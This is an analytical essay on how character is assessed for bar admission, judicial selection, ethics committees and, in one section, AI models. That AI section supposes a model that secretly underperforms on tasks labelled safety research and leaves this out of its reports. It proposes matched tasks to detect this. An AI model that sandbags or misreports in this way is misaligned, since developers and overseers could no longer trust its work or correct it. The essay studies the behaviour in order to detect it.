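The best-known study of the review is *Moral Character as a Professional Credential* (1985) by Deborah Rhode, a legal ethicist who interviewed bar examiners across the United States. As Levin recounts, 41 per cent of jurisdictions had refused nobody on character grounds, and the overall refusal rate was about 0.2 per cent. Some jurisdictions had no stated criteria. Examiners asked about applicants' sex lives, and most told Rhode that reports from employers were rarely or almost never helpful. Rhode called the requirement a "cultural showpiece". She thought the review came too early, before most applicants had felt the pressures of practice, and also too late, after they had spent years and a great deal of money on training, which made examiners reluctant to refuse them.

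A standard as vague as "good character" also leaves room for assessors' prejudices. Illinois refused to license Myra Bradwell as a lawyer because she was a married woman, and the US Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1873. The Practice explains that Rhode traced much of the stricter screening of the early twentieth century to the arrival of Eastern European immigrants, whom established lawyers saw as a threat to the profession's standing.

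Levin, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, found in 2023 that some of this had improved. Boards seem to have stopped caring whether applicants live with a partner, and more states have written down their standards, although eleven still had not published any. Outcomes still depend on where someone applies. Mississippi automatically refuses most people with a felony conviction, while Massachusetts has no automatic bars. Rhode Island rejected a man partly because he resisted demands for papers from a custody dispute. He had applied to Massachusetts at the same time, and it did not require them. Washington State's supreme court overturned a board's refusal to admit Tara Simmons, who had served time in prison for drug and other offences. The court compared her with a man with a similar history whom an earlier board had admitted, and found no sufficient difference in their attitudes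 "except for their gender".

These cases suggest low reliability, but nobody knows how low. A court could find out by giving the same hundred anonymised files to two boards and counting the disagreements. Outsiders can't run even a rough version of this test, because most boards publish neither their decisions nor their reasons. Only seven jurisdictions had recently released any figures. One New York committee member said in the 1970s that publishing the number of refusals would "ruin the mystique".

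Refusals remain rare where figures exist. *The Folly of Expecting Evil* (Levin, 2015) reports about one a year in Colorado, one or two a year in Connecticut, and 0.18 to 1 per cent of applicants in some other states. The National Conference of Bar Examiners issued an updated standard form in 2026, but a better form would still leave open the more basic question of whether applicants' answers predict anything.

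### The Connecticut study

Levin, Zozula and Siegelman (2015), in *The Questionable Character of the Bar's Character and Fitness Inquiry*, made the first rigorous attempt to find out. Connecticut admitted 6,159 lawyers from 1989 to 1992, and by 2009 it had disciplined 152 of them, about 2.5 per cent. The researchers compared the admission files of these 152 with those of 1,198 who had not been disciplined. They dropped seven files with missing data, which left 1,343 to analyse.

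The files did contain warning signs of later discipline. *A Study of the Relationship Between Bar Admissions Data and Subsequent Lawyer Discipline*, a summary published by LSAC, the council that runs the law school admission test, lists the statistically significant ones, including overdue credit accounts, traffic violations, the size of the applicant's student debt, involvement in a lawsuit and treatment for a psychological disorder. Law school grades also mattered. Similarly, British doctors with better academic results were less likely to face discipline.

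But the effects were small. Levin reports that overdue credit cards raised the likelihood of discipline by 2.7 per cent, being male by 2.5 per cent, and a history of mental health problems by 2.2 per cent, the last only for milder penalties. These are presumably percentage points, since a study with 145 disciplined lawyers could not detect such small relative changes. If so, overdue cards and being male each roughly doubled the risk, yet no board would treat being male as evidence of bad character. None of the four lawyers who had gone bankrupt before admission was later disciplined. The researchers also tried and failed to combine the signs into a model that would identify the lawyers who got into trouble.

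It is also unclear whether the signs that did predict discipline reveal character. Levin, Zozula and Siegelman suggest that some of them predict discipline because they affect the kind of job a graduate gets. For instance, a graduate with poor grades and large debts may be more likely to end up practising alone, with demanding clients and no colleague to notice a missed deadline. The same person might never have been disciplined at a large firm.

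The study covers one small state, and its measure of misconduct leaves out whatever nobody reported. It largely avoids the problem of rejected applicants leaving no record, because Connecticut had refused so few that almost all applicants are in the data. The larger gap is that the signs LSAC lists are facts about applicants' pasts, so they don't show whether an examiner's impression of an applicant's honesty predicts anything. That question is more important because boards put so much weight on candour.

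Other evidence is limited. An earlier Minnesota study found a relationship between conduct before admission and later discipline, but its design was weak, and informal tracking in Michigan found no such relationship. Prediction is also harder because most misconduct by lawyers occurs in middle age, according to *Bar Character Test Seen As Vital Despite Flaws*, an article on a law firm's website about Levin's work. A board reviewing a 27-year-old is therefore trying to predict conduct about twenty years later.

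### What a doubled risk is worth

Suppose 3 in every 100 lawyers are later disciplined, but the rate is 6 in 100 among those with a warning sign on their application form. A board receives 10,000 applications, and 1,000 of them have the sign.

| | Later disciplined | Never disciplined | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants with the sign | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |
| Applicants without it | 240 | 8,760 | 9,000 |
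| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

If the board refuses everyone with the sign, 94 of every 100 people it turns away would never have been disciplined. It also misses 240 of the 300 future offenders, because they don't have the sign.

In general, if the base rate is *b* and a sign multiplies it by *m*, then a share 1 − *mb* of the people refused because of that sign would have kept a clean record. For the board to be right in half of its refusals, *mb* would have to reach 0.5. With a base rate of 3 per cent, the sign would have to multiply the risk almost seventeen times, and no sign in the Connecticut files came close.

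Being wrong most of the time is not always unreasonable. Airport scanners stop thousands of harmless passengers, but the cost to each is a minute's delay. Let *H* be the harm that a refusal prevents when the applicant would have misbehaved, and *C* the cost of refusing someone who would not. Refusal does more good than harm only if

*mb* × *H* > (1 − *mb*) × *C*

With *mb* at 0.06, *H* must be nearly sixteen times *C* to justify refusal. That might hold for a lawyer who would have emptied several clients' accounts, but discipline also covers much milder failings, and a wrong refusal denies somebody a career. Asking applicants for an explanation harms them far less than refusing them, so a sign far too weak to justify refusal can easily justify a letter.

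### Deterrence, self-selection and public trust

Defenders of the review can reply that the refusal rate may be low because the review works as a deterrent. People with something serious to hide may never apply to law school, and students who know that a board will read their records may behave better. Levin accepts that nobody can rule this out, and that the few applicants whom boards do refuse might have caused great harm.

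The argument holds only if most of the people who stay away would have misbehaved, and some evidence suggests that the review also deters others. Levin cites a Stanford survey of 47 people with criminal records who were considering law school. More than half named the character review among their three main reasons for not yet applying. Some probably overestimated the risk of rejection. An article on the American Bar Association's website called a criminal record a "virtually insurmountable hurdle", although Simmons and Padlock both overcame it. Black and Latino Americans are arrested and imprisoned disproportionately often, so the discouragement affects them more. Questions about mental health also deter some law students from seeking treatment, which is unlikely to make them safer lawyers.

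This kind of deterrence is also a poor basis for a public institution, because it depends on secrecy and works only while applicants overestimate how strict the review is. The New York committees of the 1970s seem to have feared that publishing their figures would stop the review from scaring people off.

The remaining defence is that the review reassures clients that they can trust lawyers and shows new lawyers what the profession expects of them. Polls give this little support, since The Practice notes that the American public's opinion of lawyers' honesty has been low for decades, though it might have been lower still without the review. If reassurance is the main benefit, a much shorter review could provide it, and this is roughly what Levin recommends. Her 2023 essay proposes limiting many questions to the previous five years, asking about conduct instead of diagnoses, dropping personal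 references, and having boards publish their decisions. Because the current review predicts very little, these changes would barely reduce its predictive power.

### Whether people have characters at all

Some philosophers think that reviewers fail to predict conduct because the broad traits they look for, such as honesty or compassion, hardly exist. Gilbert Harman, in *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology* (1999), and John Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), argued from psychology experiments that people's conduct depends much more on their circumstances than on such traits. This view is called situationism.

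In one of the experiments, by John Darley and Daniel Batson, seminary students walked to another building to give a talk, each passing a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students who believed they had time to spare, 63 per cent stopped to help, compared with 10 per cent of those who had been told they were late. Someone trying to predict which students would stop would have done better to ask whether they were running late than to review their characters.

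Doris also drew on a 1920s study in which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. A child who cheated in one kind of test was only slightly more likely than others to cheat in a different kind, and the average correlation was about 0.23. Doris thought that people do have stable dispositions, but narrow ones. For example, a child may reliably copy answers from a key and never take money.

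One good reply is that the late seminarians had promised to be somewhere, so some of them may have been torn between two obligations, and a compassionate person can decide such a conflict badly. Another, made by many Aristotelian philosophers, is that virtue is supposed to be rare, so finding little of it in a sample of ordinary people doesn't show that it is impossible.

The statistical reply matters more to an assessor. A correlation of 0.23 between single occasions is low, but it is more than three times the figure for Ontario's ethics stations. By the Spearman-Brown formula, nine such tests together would have a reliability of about 0.73. A person's average honesty over many occasions can therefore be fairly stable even though any one occasion reveals little. The situationists are right about the single arrest or unpaid credit card that is the usual evidence in a bar applicant's file,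 but their argument is weaker against a long and varied record.

Levin reports that in workplace research, personality traits such as conscientiousness have some connection with ethical conduct, but so do the issue at stake and the person's organisation, and lawyers take many of their standards from the lawyers around them. If dispositions are as narrow as Doris thought, a board should prefer evidence from situations that resemble legal work. It would learn more from how Maya handled the money as treasurer of a student society than from her parking fines.

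### Whether an AI model has a character to review

An AI model has no childhood, debts or life outside its work, but it may still have dispositions, meaning tendencies to act in certain ways in certain circumstances. An assessor can look for these without deciding whether the model is conscious. They are in one respect easier to study than a person's, because a model's parameters stay fixed after training unless somebody changes them, and an assessor can put the model in the same situation a thousand times. A bar examiner has to estimate Maya's risk from what happened to other people with similar files, whereas an assessor can measure how often a particular model lies in a given situation.

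It is harder to tell whether the dispositions amount to anything as broad as honesty. *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) tests for one kind of coherence. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered a questionnaire about abstract values, such as how much it matters whether someone was harmed, and then judged a set of short stories about wrongdoing. The models were about as consistent as people within the questionnaire and within the stories, but the values a model endorsed did not match its verdicts on the stories.

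Both of those models are long obsolete, but later work supports the same conclusion, including the mismatch Jung's group found between questionnaires and reference letters. In Libert's simulated jobs, a change of wording could reverse a model's decision. Situationists were struck that being late could make a seminarian walk past a sick man, but lateness is at least some reason to hurry, whereas rephrasing an instruction without changing its content gives a model no reason to decide differently. By this standard, current models fit the situationist picture better than people do. A review that asked a model about its values, or inferred its general honesty from a few incidents, would therefore be even less informative than the bar's review.

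A model could also be inconsistent in a more worrying way, by doing some of its work badly without saying so. Suppose a developer gives a model two equally hard sets of coding tasks, and describes one as safety research and the other as research to make models more capable. The model completes far fewer of the tasks described as safety research, and its reports don't mention that it tried less hard on them.

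The reason might be an ethical objection, for instance if some of the safety tasks involve teaching other models to evade monitoring. The objection may be defensible, and may even be a sign that the model was responding to a moral consideration, but concealing it is not defensible. A bar examiner would recognise this pattern. An employer can argue with or replace someone who openly refuses a task, but will rely on bad work if that person quietly does the task badly. Assessors should therefore test a model's candour about what it has and hasn't done separately from its verdicts. The matched tasks are a good template for such a test because they compare what the system did with what it was able to do, and don't depend on its own account.

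An AI system's dispositions may not last from one version to the next. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for successful work, could give a new version a bad habit that the old one never had. A clean record for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, even when both come from the same company. A person's character may also change over 20 years, but usually not as quickly as a model can change when developers retrain it over a few weeks.

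### The developer as the applicant

Much of the bar's procedure suits the company that built a model better than it suits the model. A model cannot fill in Maya's form, because it doesn't remember its training as she remembers her arrest, and a false answer from it may be a guess rather than a lie. The developer has the training records, chose what to reward, profits from a favourable decision, and can be penalised for deceiving the assessor. Assessors could adapt the bar's disclosure form for developers.

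| What a bar applicant discloses | What a developer could disclose |
| --- | --- |
| Arrests and charges, even without a conviction | Deceptive or harmful conduct seen in training, testing or use, even if the developer believes it has fixed the cause |
| Education and employment | How it trained the model, and which behaviour it rewarded |
| Refusal by another state's bar | Evaluations the model failed, and customers or regulators who turned it down |
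| Any recent conduct that casts doubt on fitness | Any reason to doubt the test results, such as signs that the model recognised the tests, or changes made to it since |

The developer could bear the burden of proof, as Maya does, so that missing evidence counts against release. This is easier to justify for a model than for Maya. Delaying a model costs its developer money and inconveniences its users somewhat, but it doesn't end a career, so *C* is smaller relative to *H*, which could be very large for a model with millions of users.

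Assessors would need to avoid the Wisconsin board's mistake. A developer might run the matched tasks, find that its model was holding back, and publish the result. If a regulator held that report against the developer but not against a competitor that had never run the tests, developers would learn not to run them. A sensible rule would penalise problems a developer hid much more heavily than problems it reported, and would count a failure to run an obvious test as a gap in the developer's case.

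Even an honest developer can vouch only for what it knows. Maya knows whether she took the coat, but a developer might be unable to tell why its model held back, even with access to the model, the training records and the staff who had watched it work.

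## Judicial selection and assessment by peers

Bar examiners mostly assess people who have never practised law. A candidate for a judgeship has usually practised for many years, so selectors can ask lawyers, court clerks and other judges what they saw, and hundreds of them may have watched the candidate win, lose and make mistakes.

### Integrity, impartiality and temperament

To a selector, integrity means staying honest when dishonesty would benefit the candidate. Suppose the other side in a case accidentally emails a lawyer the lowest sum it would accept. Asking her whether she would read the email is no use, because every candidate would say no. A selector learns more by asking lawyers who have opposed her whether she ever misled them, and by checking official records for disciplinary findings or unpaid tax.

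Impartiality means deciding a case on the facts and the law, whoever the parties are. It is hard to observe in a practising lawyer, because clients pay lawyers to take sides. Selectors therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as what the candidate posts online and how she treats opponents and junior staff. If she has sat part-time as a judge, they can ask lawyers from both sides of her cases about her.

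Judicial temperament is how a person handles power over other people in a courtroom. The American Bar Association's committee on federal judges includes compassion, decisiveness, open-mindedness, courtesy and patience in it. Patience can conflict with decisiveness, since a judge who lets everyone finish may be slow to decide. *Cyber-U*, by Norton and Rapoport, gives an example of open-mindedness. Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, has been surprised by how often she expected to rule one way and then ruled the other after hearing the evidence and arguments. Lawyers who appear regularly before such a judge notice that a good argument can change the result.

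### How the American Bar Association rates a nominee

The American Bar Association's committee has 18 members from across the federal circuits, the regions into which the appeal courts are divided. According to the association's *ABA plays key role in Supreme Court confirmation hearings* (2022), each member can spend 400 to 800 hours a year on the work.

Ordinarily, the nominee first fills in a questionnaire and signs waivers that open confidential files, such as bar disciplinary records. The committee member from the nominee's circuit reads the nominee's writings and conducts forty or more confidential interviews with judges and lawyers, including former opponents. The member then interviews the nominee and raises any serious criticisms without revealing who made them. The committee then votes to rate the nominee "well qualified", "qualified" or "not qualified". Members can recuse themselves.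 When Noel explained to the Senate why the committee had rated Amy Coney Barrett "well qualified" for the Supreme Court, he noted that the member who would normally have led the inquiry had done so.

Confidentiality matters because many of the people interviewed will later argue cases before the nominee. But it also makes accusations harder to rebut, since the nominee doesn't know who made them.

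In May 2025 Pamela Bondi, then Attorney General, sent the committee a letter that accused it of favouring Democratic presidents' nominees and ended its access to the waivers, the questionnaire and the interview with the nominee. The committee still rates nominees and can still interview their colleagues, but it can no longer check the colleagues' testimony against confidential records, and nominees can no longer reply to it. The ratings therefore depend more on testimony, the part of the process that critics distrust. Nomination Notes' *The ABA's more limited access to judicial nominees begs a question* points out that the process turned up disturbing information during Trump's first term, and that the committee could now be missing similar facts.

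### How England and Wales selects judges

England and Wales once relied on peers' opinions far more than the American committee does. Counsel's *The new judicial skills abilities framework* describes the "secret soundings" and the "tap on the shoulder", by which officials privately asked senior judges whom to appoint. Parliament replaced this system with the *Constitutional Reform Act 2005*, which requires the Judicial Appointments Commission to select solely on merit but makes good character a minimum standard, forbidding the Commission to select anyone whose character it doubts.

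To assess merit, the commission publishes its criteria and asks candidates for evidence that they meet them. Large competitions may include an online test built around a scenario from the job, and referees comment on the candidate's work. At the selection day, a candidate might play a judge dealing with a litigant who has no lawyer and keeps interrupting. Every candidate faces the same litigant, so the panel can compare them. The American committee has no such common task. The exercise gives only limited evidence of patience, because candidates know the litigant is acting and most people can be patient for twenty minutes.

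The Judicial Appointments Commission's *Good character guidance 2024* (2024) tells candidates what to declare, and a group of commissioners, the Selection and Character Committee, considers their declarations. As a general guide, the committee may accept someone six years after a police caution or 11 years after a criminal conviction. It is unlikely to accept anyone who has been to prison or a driver with more than six current penalty points. People removed from a profession for misconduct cannot become judges. Candidates cannot use a confidentiality agreement to justify an omission, and as with the American bar, an omission can itself count against them.

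Two features of the guidance would improve many other character reviews. The commission looks for patterns across minor incidents that would not matter on their own. It also considers that lawyers in some fields, such as criminal or mental health work, attract more complaints whatever their conduct, so a raw count would penalise them for the clients they represent.

The stated main purpose of the guidance is public confidence in the judiciary, and candidates must declare anything that might damage the judiciary's reputation. A rule about penalty points can serve that purpose even if people who speed make good judges. If that is the reason for the rule, it would be a mistake to treat a refusal as a prediction that the candidate would have judged badly.

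### What the ratings predict

According to Courthouse News, Bay answered the charge of political bias by saying that the committee had rated nearly 97 per cent of nominees qualified or well qualified over the previous 20 years, including those of the first Trump administration. The association also says that it ignores ideology.

Bay's figure combines the two passing grades, so it can't show whether politics affects who gets the higher one. A 2001 study by James Lindgren of Northwestern University suggested that it did. Among nominees with similar credentials, the odds of a "well qualified" rating were 7 to 10 times higher for Bill Clinton's nominees than for those of the first President Bush. If a Bush nominee had an even chance of the top grade, a comparable Clinton nominee would have had a chance of about 88 to 91 per cent. The study appeared in a publication critical of the association,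 and the summary in *Barwatch Bulletin for March 2009* (2009) comes from the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' group. Nominees with similar credentials on paper may also have differed in ways that their colleagues knew about, but a gap that large still needs an explanation, which a high overall pass rate doesn't provide.

Comparisons between presidents can also mislead when only one of them consulted the committee before nominating. According to a 2009 guide from the American Bar Association, every president from 1953 to 2000 consulted it first, while George W. Bush sent names to the Senate first. A president who consults the committee first can quietly drop a person with a poor rating, who then never appears in the figures. Lindgren's result is not affected, because both of the presidents he compared consulted the committee first.

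In *How Judicial Qualification Ratings May Disadvantage Minority and Female Candidates* (2014), the political scientist Maya Sen found that women and ethnic minority nominees tended to receive lower ratings than white men with similar education, experience and party ties. She also found that ratings did not predict how often higher courts would reverse a judge's decisions. Reversals are a poor measure of integrity or temperament, since a judge can be rude or biased and still get the law right. But supporters of the ratings have no comparable evidence that the ratings predict anything else better, which makes the lower ratings for women and minorities hard to defend.

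Some poor ratings reflect a nominee's inexperience rather than their character. The Advocate reported that the committee rated ten of Trump's first-term nominees not qualified. One was Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, whom the Senate confirmed despite the rating. The committee cited "the short time she has actually practiced law" and her lack of trial experience. An assessor can count years of practice without interviewing anyone, so a rating of this kind doesn't test whether peers can recognise good character.

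### Rating judges already in office

Several US states ask lawyers to rate the judges they have appeared before. Alaska's Judicial Council also surveys jurors, police officers and court staff. These assessors have all seen the judge at work, but different groups notice different things. For example, a juror may notice impatience that a lawyer has grown used to.

Surveys of this kind can also be biased. Rebecca Gill, Sylvia Lazos and Mallory Waters studied lawyers' ratings of judges around Las Vegas in *Are Judicial Performance Evaluations Fair to Women and Minorities?* (2011). Female judges and judges from ethnic minorities scored significantly lower than male and white judges, and objective measures of performance didn't explain the gap. The study covered a single county, and no objective measure captures courtesy well, so some of the gap could reflect real differences. Prejudice seems more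 likely, since Sen found a similar pattern among federal nominees, who were rated by different assessors.

### What colleagues see, and why they may not say it

The best reason to ask peers is that they saw how the candidate behaved when nobody was testing her. A lawyer who opposed her for ten years knows whether she returned emails sent to her by mistake, whether she kept oral agreements, and how she spoke to a trainee who lost a file. No examination can recreate the pressure of losing a real case while believing that nobody would find out what she did.

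Peers can also interpret what they see. The ABA Journal's *High Benchmarks* argues that people with similar training and experience are best placed to judge a nominee. A layperson watching a fierce cross-examination may not know whether the lawyer was being unfair or doing the job well. But peers may share the profession's blind spots, and may see "judicial temperament" most readily in people who resemble the judges they already know.

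Personal interests distort testimony too. Friends exaggerate, rivals settle scores, and lawyers who expect to appear before the nominee have a reason to avoid criticism. Politics can affect even witnesses who sincerely believe they are describing character, since it is easy to see a political opponent's firmness as arrogance. Interviewing more people reduces the effect of an occasional grudge, but does much less to correct a bias that most of the witnesses share. Forty people repeating the same story they heard about a nominee are also not forty independent sources.

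Selectors can reduce these distortions by asking about particular events. A request such as "Tell me about a time when she had to correct something she had told the court" produces an account that the selector can check, whereas "Is she honest?" invites an expression of loyalty. Former opponents are especially good witnesses because they have little incentive to praise the candidate and had good reason to notice misconduct.

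### AI models decide the judges' cases

Researchers have given AI models two cases that legal scholars first used to study human judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn asked 31 US federal judges to decide an appeal based on a real war crimes trial. A court had convicted a general of helping an army that committed atrocities. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he directed his help specifically at the crimes.

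Each judge received one of two precedents (earlier rulings on the point), one supporting the conviction and the other supporting reversal. Each also read about either a remorseful general who had worked for reconciliation after the war or an unrepentant one who publicly ridiculed the tribunal. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the two generals' convictions differed by 45 per cent. No judge mentioned the general's attitude in their written reasons. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) reported that 91 students at elite American law schools who decided the same appeal followed the precedent and were largely unaffected by which general they read about.

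In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o each of the four versions of the appeal 25 times. The model behaved like the students. When the precedent supported convicting the remorseful general, the model upheld his conviction in all 25 runs, whereas only about 40 per cent of the judges did. Posner and Saran then told the model that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. The model acknowledged the general's good works but dismissed them as irrelevant.

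In 12 of 14 further trials, most of them with newer models, the results were also closer to the students' than to the judges'. Immunity to sympathy was less common than the original result suggested. In four of the eight trials in which a model read the full documents, the general's attitude affected the decision, once in the wrong direction. Differences between the models are a more likely reason that GPT-4o missed the cues than the one Posner and Saran suggest, which is that it had read summaries. By their own account, the cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

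Their second study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a more ordinary case, which Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges in *Law Matters* (2022). A passenger was badly injured in a car crash, and the judge had to choose which state's law governed her damages. Nebraska law would give her the full $750,000 for pain and similar losses, but Kansas law capped the award at $250,000. Some judges had to follow a fixed rule that applied the law of the state where the crash happened. Others had a looser standard that applied the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to mean the state where both parties lived.

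GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each gave the answer that the experimenters counted as correct in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52 per cent of the time. Sympathy for either party had no detectable effect on the judges in this case, so the war crimes result may not apply to judges in general.

### What following the law shows about a judge

The judges may not have been guessing, even though they scored only 52 per cent. They applied the cap in 31 per cent of cases, although the experimenters' reading of the law called for it in 46 per cent. Some may have thought it unjust to leave a disfigured woman with a third of her damages. Posner and Saran also doubt that the looser standard had only one right answer, in which case some of the "errors" were legitimate judgements. GPT-4.1, an older model, scored 50 per cent by always applying the law of the state where both people lived, which was right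 in every case under the standard and wrong in every case under the rule. The percentage of correct decisions therefore doesn't show whether a judge departed from the law on principle or out of confusion, or whether a model simply applied the same law every time.

The experiments provide good evidence about one part of impartiality, because they show whether a model's decision changes when only the defendant is different. No referee can say this about a human candidate, because nobody has seen her decide the same case twice for different people. This evidence is better than forty opinions about whether someone is fair, but only for the details that the researchers varied.

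GPT-5's decisions don't show whether it has integrity or a judicial temperament, because nobody offered it anything for deciding wrongly and it had no frightened witness or angry litigant to treat well or badly. Its written reasons don't settle the question either. In a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said it was unclear whether the reasons an AI system gives actually drive its decisions. The same is true of the federal judges, who explained their war crimes decisions without mentioning the factor that seems to have influenced them most.

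Many people also want a judge to recognise when a rule produces an injustice. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions in total, that compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The humans balanced the rule against the justice of the case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. They seem to have treated the instruction as deciding which consideration counted, whereas judging well requires giving proper weight to both.

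A judge can show that skill even while following the law. Norton says if the law compels a bad result, she will "hold my nose and do it". But she may add a footnote saying she dislikes the result, urge the higher court to reconsider, or warn the lawyers early that they would do better to settle. In Posner and Saran's experiments, her decision and a model's mechanical one would get the same score.

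Posner and Saran think GPT-4o was probably a worse judge than the professionals because it decided like students, and few people want students as judges. This argument is weak because students, though inexperienced, may still be right to ignore a general's remorse when the question is what the prosecution had to prove. The judges also upheld the remorseful general's conviction more often when the precedent favoured reversing it than when it favoured upholding it, which is hard to call wisdom. With only 31 judges spread over four versions of the case, this pattern may be due to chance, and so may some of what looks like mature judgement.

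Agreement with human judges is no safer a standard. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that the sentences given by every model it tested were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were, and concluded that models can sentence more accurately. But anyone who always gives a typical sentence will be close to the average, even if the average is too harsh. Models can also be individually consistent and still disagree with each other. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems were asked whether to break a contract for a better deal if the other side would receive full compensation. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9 per cent of cases. A court that adopted either model would get predictable decisions, but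 it would also be choosing a theory of contract, perhaps without noticing.

### Who could be a referee for an AI system

Experiments can't replace testimony from someone who has watched the candidate at work for years. An AI system has no longtime colleagues in the ordinary sense, so an assessor who wants such testimony has to decide whom to ask.

The developer's staff know the system best, but they are loyal to the developer and often have money at stake. Rival companies know where to look for faults and have an interest in finding them. Like an opposing lawyer's evidence, theirs is useful if the assessor can check it. Users see the system in real use, but each sees only a small part of its work, and those it has flattered may rate it too highly.

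Another AI model would be a peer of the system being assessed, and could read far more of its work than any human referee. But the bar association's argument for peers, that similar training helps one lawyer understand another, applies poorly to AI models, because two models with similar training may make the same mistakes and fail to see them.

The best referees for an AI system are probably the people who work beside it and understand the job, along with the people its actions affect. If a landlord uses an AI agent to negotiate over unpaid rent, the landlord can say whether it collected the money, and the tenants can say whether it lied to them or threatened things it had no power to do. The tenants are the nearest equivalent of opposing lawyers, and a developer choosing its own referees would be unlikely to suggest them.

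Such witnesses may have the whole exchange in writing, so an assessor needn't rely on memories of a hearing ten years ago, as with a judge's former colleagues. They would need some of the same protection, because a hospital that depends on a developer's software has as much reason to keep quiet as a lawyer who will appear before the nominee. The Judicial Appointments Commission's rule on confidentiality agreements would also be worth copying. A developer would have to release its customers from any such agreement before the assessor considered its application.

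## Panels of assessors

Referees for an AI system will often disagree, as lawyers do about a judge, and someone has to turn their opinions into one decision. Institutions usually give that job to a panel, a group of assessors who judge the same candidate and reach a joint result. Examples are the American Bar Association's committee and the Judicial Appointments Commission's interview panels.

A panel can reduce random error, since five assessors are unlikely to all be tired or distracted at once. It can bring in a wider range of moral views. A Catholic priest, a utilitarian and a disability campaigner will notice different things in the same case. A panel can also make a decision more legitimate, meaning that the people it affects have reason to accept it even if they would have decided differently.

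These aims can conflict. Suppose a medical school tries out ten examiners on recordings of an ethics station and keeps the five whose marks agree best. Its reliability figures will improve. But the five it dropped may have given low marks because they thought the students were too quick to dismiss a parent's religious objection to a blood transfusion. If so, the school has lost a moral view, and its figures look the same as if it had dropped five careless examiners. Legitimacy can also conflict with accuracy, because a panel member who represents a patients' group may feel bound to vote as the group expects, whatever the facts of the case.

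### How much error a panel removes

Suppose that each assessor's score is the score the candidate deserves plus an error, that the errors have variance *s*², and that the errors of any two assessors correlate at *r*. The sum of *n* errors then has a variance of *ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*². The first term comes from the individual assessors and the second from the pairs. To get the average, we divide the sum by *n*, which divides its variance by *n*²:

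error variance of the average = *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

For five assessors whose errors correlate at 0.1, the bracket is 0.1 + 0.9/5 = 0.28, so 28 per cent of a single assessor's error variance remains. If their errors correlate at 0.6, the bracket is 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68, so 68 per cent remains. Recruiting more assessors shrinks only the second term. With *r* at 0.6, even fifty assessors would leave 61 per cent, much more than five assessors leave with *r* at 0.1.

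The correlation between assessors here comes from mistakes they share, such as all being charmed by the same confident manner. It is therefore unwelcome, unlike the correlation between exam cases in the Spearman-Brown formula, which came from real differences between candidates.

Discussion before scoring can raise *r*. Suppose five examiners watch a student break bad news to a mother, and the chair speaks first, calling the student cold. One colleague assumes the chair noticed something, and another doesn't want an argument. If the chair was wrong, several scores now contain the same error, and their agreement makes them look more reliable. Rank can make this worse. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* cites interviews with members of Swedish committees on animal experiments, which found that hierarchies characterised the meetings.

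Discussion can also reduce error. If one examiner saw the student take the mother's hand while the others were looking at their checklists, the others should hear about it. A panel can still get much of this benefit if its members write down their scores before they talk, revise them afterwards if they wish, and keep both sets.

### Committees that reviewed the same application

Research ethics committees provide unusually good evidence about how consistently panels make moral decisions, because researchers can send the same application to several of them. *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee Decision-Making* (Angell, Sutton and colleagues, 2006) compared the decisions of three committees in one English health region on 18 applications. Each application went to one committee in the normal way and to the other two as a dummy that was not labelled as one. All three committees made the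 same decision on 11 applications. On one of the other seven, the first committee called the study unacceptable, the second thought it outside the committees' remit, and the third asked for changes or more information.

Committees would often have agreed by chance, because about four fifths of all the decisions were "provisional", the label for requests of that last kind. Agreement on 11 out of 18 applications is therefore weaker evidence of consistency than it would otherwise be. The usual correction is kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. To calculate it, Angell and colleagues counted the single outright approval as provisional. Any two committees then agreed 76 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent expected by chance, so kappa is (0.759 − 0.663)/(1 − 0.663), or about 0.29. With so few applications, the plausible range runs from −0.06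 to 0.73.

Later studies used fewer applications and more committees. Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, sent one application to 12 British committees whose members did not know that others were reviewing it. The trial would compare two common practices, stopping or continuing milk feeds while premature babies have a blood transfusion. It would enrol babies unless their parents opted out. Nine committees approved the trial, and three refused it because of the opt-out.

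Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed the minutes of those meetings along with two exercises run by England's Health Research Authority, which oversees the committees. For each committee, they calculated the share of its points that more than half the committees had raised.

| Proposed study | Committees | Opinions | Pairs of committees that disagreed | Average share of widely raised points |
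| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feeding premature babies during transfusions | 12 | 9 approved, 3 refused | 41% | 0.32 |
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 51% | 0.23 |
| Boxes for babies who sleep beside their parents | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 39% | 0.35 |

The committees in the last two exercises knew they were taking part in a comparison and could not question the researchers, so they might have agreed more in a normal review. The measure in the last column is also flawed, because it gives a lower score to a committee that spots a real danger all the others missed. Training committees to score well on it would therefore narrow the range of dangers they identify.

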